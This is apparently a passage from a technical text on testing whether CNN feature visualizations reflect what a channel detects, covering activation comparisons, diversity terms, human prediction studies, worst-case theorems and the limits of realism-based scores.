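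A differentiable renderer can compute gradients for all of a scene's properties at once, whereas moving a light or rotating an object tests one property at a time. In *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) computed these gradients for measures such as glare and average brightness, without optimizing the scene. They found that the most influential parts of the same scene differed greatly between measures. Gradients of a channel's activation could help identify which lights, surfaces or positions to vary first, though they describe only the effects of small changes to the current scene.

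## Testing whether a visualization shows the feature

An image may be readable because of the network, the parameterization or a prior, and the image alone does not show which. A practitioner can investigate by comparing the channel's activation on the image with its activation on photographs, repeating the run under other conditions, looking for other things that activate the same channel, and predicting how the channel will respond to new photographs. Each check takes more work than the one before, and only the predictions test an interpretation directly.

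### Comparing the activation with that of photographs

The program runs the finished image, a few thousand photographs and a few images of plain noise through the network without random transformations, and records the objective for each. If the finished image scores below the strongest photographs, it is probably missing part of the feature, because the regularizer was too strong or the run was too short. If it scores far above every photograph, it is an extreme stimulus, and its content may never occur at that strength in a real picture.

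The noise images are necessary because an activation of zero is not always neutral. Bladon and Bent tested five noise images for each brain region in TRIBE v2. For the motion area MT, noise gave a predicted activation of −0.21, so the optimized image's 0.49 was 0.70 above noise. For the face area, noise gave −0.02, so zero was nearly neutral there.

Recording neighboring channels or regions is also useful. Bladon and Bent's image for the visual area V3 gave 0.18 in V3 but 0.25 in V4, even though the objective subtracted the average over the rest of the cortex. Such an image provides little evidence about what distinguishes V3.

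The gap between optimized images and photographs also depends on how the network was trained. *Don't trust your eyes* reports a large gap for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a smaller one for an adversarially trained version, where some photographs scored higher than the visualization. A large gap is therefore a reason not to call an optimized image typical, but it doesn't justify discarding the image.

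Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a maximally activating image may leave out weaker triggers, such as a feature that produces 70% of the maximal activation.

### Repeating the run and changing the parameterization

Bladon and Bent's five runs for the face area all produced facial features, but in different arrangements. The arrangement therefore depended on the run, while the features came from something the runs shared, which could be the model, the parameterization or the penalty. The same settings produced no faces for the other regions, which suggests that the features came from the model.

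It makes sense to note what appears in most runs before choosing an image to show, and to choose the image by a rule fixed in advance. One rule is to choose the image with the highest activation, though that image is not always the clearest.

Getting the same image from different random seeds is fairly weak evidence that the image shows the feature. As early as 2009, Erhan and colleagues usually reached the same final image from different random starts, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). A more demanding test repeats the optimization with three setups: scaled Fourier coefficients, Fourier coefficients with fixed magnitudes, and pixels with a total variation penalty. A shape that appears in all three probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of one of them.

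However, all three methods favor broad shapes, so if a channel detects fine stripes, they may all produce similar images without stripes. A pattern that persists may also still be adversarial, since unconstrained optimization produces noise from every seed. Reproducibility is necessary for an interpretation but doesn't make it correct.

### Looking for several kinds of trigger

One channel may respond to several things, and separate runs can all end at the same one. Olah and colleagues address this in *Feature Visualization* by optimizing several images together and rewarding differences between them. For each image they compute the Gram matrix of a layer, which also appears in style transfer:

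Gᵢⱼ = Σ layerₙ(x, y, i) · layerₙ(x, y, j)

The sum runs over all positions x, y, and i and j are channels. Written as one long list per image, these matrices give the diversity term

C = −Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) G(a) · G(b) / (‖G(a)‖ · ‖G(b)‖)

where a and b are two of the images. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, equal to 1 when the two lists are proportional. The optimizer maximizes the usual objective for every image plus a weighted C.

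Suppose the first image activates a fur channel with a strength of 2 at one position and nothing else, so its matrix has a single nonzero entry, 4. A second image with the same fur in another corner has the same matrix, because the matrix sums over positions, so the optimizer can't lower the similarity below 1 by moving the fur. Adding an unrelated eye that activates another channel with a strength of 2, away from the fur, gives the second matrix two nonzero entries of 4. The similarity then falls to 16/(4 · √32) ≈ 0.71, although the fur that activates the target is unchanged.

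For one channel of GoogLeNet, the ordinary visualization had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues added a diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which no single image had suggested.

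Olah and colleagues also found that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another, can add unrelated objects, such as eyes, and can divide a feature unnaturally. For a channel that responds to balls, the images mixed different kinds of ball instead of separating soccer balls from golf balls. A quick test is to cover the suspicious part with gray and measure the activation again. If the activation hardly changes, the diversity term probably added that part.

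Nguyen and colleagues obtained variety from the starting images instead. For a class in a network similar to AlexNet, they proceeded as follows:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
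3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster.
5. Start an ordinary optimization, with total variation and jitter, from each average.

The images for "movie theater" showed rows of seats inside and a lit facade outside. Those for "bell pepper" showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation photographs that activated each unit most. The visualization of one unit mixed a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top photographs also included whales and sharks, so the unit may respond to underwater scenes in general.

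When optimization starts from a photograph, the result can retain the photograph's colors and layout. In one trial for the class "fishing reel", a run that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish and no reels. The network may count fish as evidence for a reel, or the photograph may have steered the optimizer toward fish. Optimizing an unrelated class from the same photograph would help distinguish these explanations, because fish in both results would suggest that the photograph was the cause.

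Optimization can also miss variants that a unit responds to. For one hidden unit, runs started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. Runs started from stuffed or cut-open peppers ended at whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned about the stuffing, or that the optimizer may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starts. So a missing variant is poor evidence that the network ignores it. The number of clusters is not evidence either, because the researcher sets it by hand.

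### Predicting the response to new photographs

An interpretation such as "this channel detects fur" says which photographs should activate the channel, so one can test it:

1. Write the interpretation down in words.
2. Collect photographs that played no part in forming it. Include some that separate it from its rivals, such as fur without a face and a hairless dog's face.
3. Predict which photographs will give the higher activations.
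4. Measure the activations, and count the wrong predictions as well as the right ones.

The photographs should cover the whole range of activations, because photographs from only the top of the range can't show how often the channel stays inactive when the feature is present. Editing a photograph gives stronger evidence than choosing one, because only the edited part changes. The earlier experiment on the captioning network did this by erasing the bird from its branch.

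A successful test supports the interpretation but doesn't necessarily show that the image helped. Someone might have reached the same interpretation from dataset examples, or guessed right without any help. Measuring what the image contributes requires comparing people who see different material but do the same prediction task.

### How much the images help people

Borowski and colleagues ran such a study on GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for one channel, nine that activated it strongly and nine very weakly. The reference images were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in one condition and photographs in another. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and tried to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. They learned the right answer after each trial.

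In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many errors with them as with photographs. People were also more confident with photographs, and nearly four seconds faster when they answered correctly.

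In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and lay participants did not differ significantly. In the first experiment, channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and photographs still worked better. This counters the suspicion that published examples are unusually favorable, at least for this task.

The task favors photographs in one respect, because the misleading correlations that optimization is supposed to remove do not hurt participants' accuracy and may even improve it. Suppose a channel responds to branches, and its top photographs all show birds on branches. A participant who believes that the channel detects birds will still choose the right photograph, because the next strongly activating one probably shows a bird on a branch too.

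After reviewers and audiences had raised the question of causes, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that requires knowing what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide, about 40% of the image's width. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. In the bird example, they would have to know whether covering the bird or the branch reduces the activation more.

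The study recruited 323 people online, and the main comparison used 50 for each kind of reference image. The five conditions were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no references. The table compares the results with those of the simpler task, including an online repetition with 260 people.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
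|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Same task, second experiment, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| Same task, one reference image | about 65% | 73% | – |
| Same task, online, 260 people | 65% | 84% | – |
| Choose the less harmful square | about 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The online repetition confirmed the advantage of photographs, but in the task with squares, every kind of reference image gave about the same accuracy. Each kind was significantly better than no references, but only by about seven percentage points. A simple rule that needs no references, choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, was correct 63% of the time.

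Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that synthetic images give people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that the two kinds of image contain the same information. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so the task may leave little room for any aid to improve accuracy. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, and in some trials that difference was small. A fixed-size square often covers several things at once, so smaller or better-fitting edits, such as removing one object, would be a more precise test.

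Both studies tested one visualization method on one network. Later studies found that people predicted activations better with images from MACO and VITAL than with Fourier images. Those studies compared the newer images with other synthetic images or with no images, so they don't show whether the newer images help people more than photographs do. The test of accentuated photographs on GoogLeNet did compare them with dataset examples, but the difference was within the margin of error.

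### Comparing the network's internal responses

*Don't trust your eyes* tests the image without asking people. If the visualization of a class shows what the network looks for in photographs, it should activate much the same units on the way to the output as photographs of that class do. The test uses the class outputs of GoogLeNet, because for these everyone knows what the unit should respond to. For each layer, it computes the rank correlation r between the activations for two images and places the result on a scale:

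similarity = (r_vis − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

Here r_vis is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same between photographs of one class, and r_other between photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means the visualization resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, correlations of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 give a similarity of 0.2.

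The comparison covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualizations thus reached a high class score largely without the intermediate activations that photographs produce.

To check whether any unusual image would fail, the paper repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of the classes GoogLeNet was trained to recognize. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind still resembled each other more than the visualizations resembled ordinary photographs, so an ordinary change of dataset is evidently not enough to explain the result.

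The paper goes further than its evidence when it concludes that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation includes every unit in a layer at every position, whether or not the unit contributes to the class. An image that isolates a cause, such as a branch without its bird, should lack many of the usual activations, which would lower its similarity. A correlation near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects is still a bad sign, because a picture with a bus's wheels and windows should share at least some activations with photographs of buses.

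A high similarity would not prove that the image is right either. The paper's example is a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, although it hides that only the grass matters. The test is most useful for comparing methods on the same network. For a channel inside the network, the photographs that activate it most could replace the class photographs.

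### What the most activating image can guarantee

Even a perfect optimizer would not fully show how a unit responds to other images. *Don't trust your eyes* treats a unit as a function f that maps an image with values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes that the user knows the most and least activating images and their activations, fₘₐₓ and fₘᵢₙ. The user may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images from this information.

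Always guessing the midpoint of the unit's activation range gives an error of at most half the range, (fₘₐₓ − fₘᵢₙ)/2. The paper proves that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for a general neural network. For every rule and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same two images and activations, and the rule's error on f′ is at least half the range for some input.

For example, suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness x, and a unit's activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. The activation might stay near 0 until x = 0.9 and then climb steeply, or climb almost to 1 by x = 0.1 and then level off. The extreme images are the same in both cases, but at x = 0.5 one activation is near 0 and the other is near 1, so any prediction made from the extreme images alone is far off for at least one of them.

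Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about f | Error that no rule can exclude |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | half the range |
| It is piecewise linear, or it is monotonic | half the range |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | half the range, unless the limit is tight |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | a quarter of the range |
| It is linear in a single input value | none |
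| It is constant | none |

A second theorem shows that no rule can guarantee the right answer for neural networks, even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even a linear unit with two inputs can be ambiguous. Suppose the most activating image has a black first pixel and a white second pixel, and the least activating image is the reverse. The unit may respond only to darkness in the first pixel or only to brightness in the second. If both pixels are white, the first kind of unit gives its minimum and the second kind its maximum. Repeated runs would help here, because the pixel that doesn't matter has a gradient of zero and keeps its random starting value. But the paper notes that the general argument extends to several maxima and to dataset examples, so photographs offer no guarantee either.

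These worst-case results prove that a misleading unit f′ exists, but the paper leaves open whether training often produces one. They are consistent with Borowski and colleagues' experiment, in which participants predicted well above chance on the units they saw. The theorems do rule out confidence based on the image alone. Measuring f on more photographs shows how it responds to inputs between the extremes.

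The theory also suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret, and the paper found some preliminary support for this. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to interpret a unit better when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of optimization (rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and the human score). A measure of how straight the whole optimization path was showed no such relation.

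### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the method can accept most of this. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization will never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself and needs to be combined with other tools. On this view, an image suggests what a channel might detect, and researchers use other methods to test whether it does. *Don't trust your eyes* similarly recommends using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it.

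The reply is sound, but only for work that includes the test. A suggestion can come from an unreliable source as long as the test is reliable, and the fur channel is a good example. The reply doesn't support the stronger claim in the same 2017 article, that optimization separates causes from correlations, if the only evidence is an image.

Optimized images should also suggest hypotheses that images easier to obtain would miss. Photographs led to better predictions than optimized images in one task and equally good ones in the other, so they are a sensible place to start. Optimized images are worth the extra effort when the photographs have several things in common and it is unclear which of them activates the feature. Regularization also affects which hypotheses the images suggest. If a parameterization suppresses stripes, people who rely on its images won't think to test for stripes.

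The reply is weakest for auditing a model from an untrusted source, because someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behavior on ordinary photographs.

### Why realism is a poor measure of faithfulness

Papers on new methods often report scores that are easier to obtain than tested predictions. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for example, is

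FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of a standard classifier's activations for the generated and the real images, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The network under study doesn't appear in the formula. A generator that ignored this network and drew good photographs would score very well.

If a classifier relies only on the grass around cows, a method with a strong prior may produce a realistic image of a cow in a meadow. The method gets a low (good) FID, other classifiers label the image a cow, and people rate it as clear. A faithful method produces only grass and does worse on all three measures. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison for this reason. Their own method has the same problem to a smaller degree, because it takes its spectrum from photographs.

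Accuracy on other classifiers is somewhat more informative, but it penalizes images that show a quirk of one network, which may be what the researcher wants to find. The visualized network's own label is also unreliable. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' images for "grocery store" showed rows of fruit, and the network labelled them "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". These images were informative because many training photographs of grocery stores also show rows of fruit, but a test of accuracy would count them as failures.

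Ratings of clarity, such as those for VITAL and EnergyDPS, also leave open whether the unit responds to what people see.

Shuffling the images between units is a simple control for any of these scores. The FID of the whole set stays the same, because the set contains the same pictures. Ratings of clarity should hardly change either, if the raters see only the images. But people who use the images to predict a unit's activations should do worse with another unit's images. If they do just as well, they learned nothing specific about the unit from its own images.
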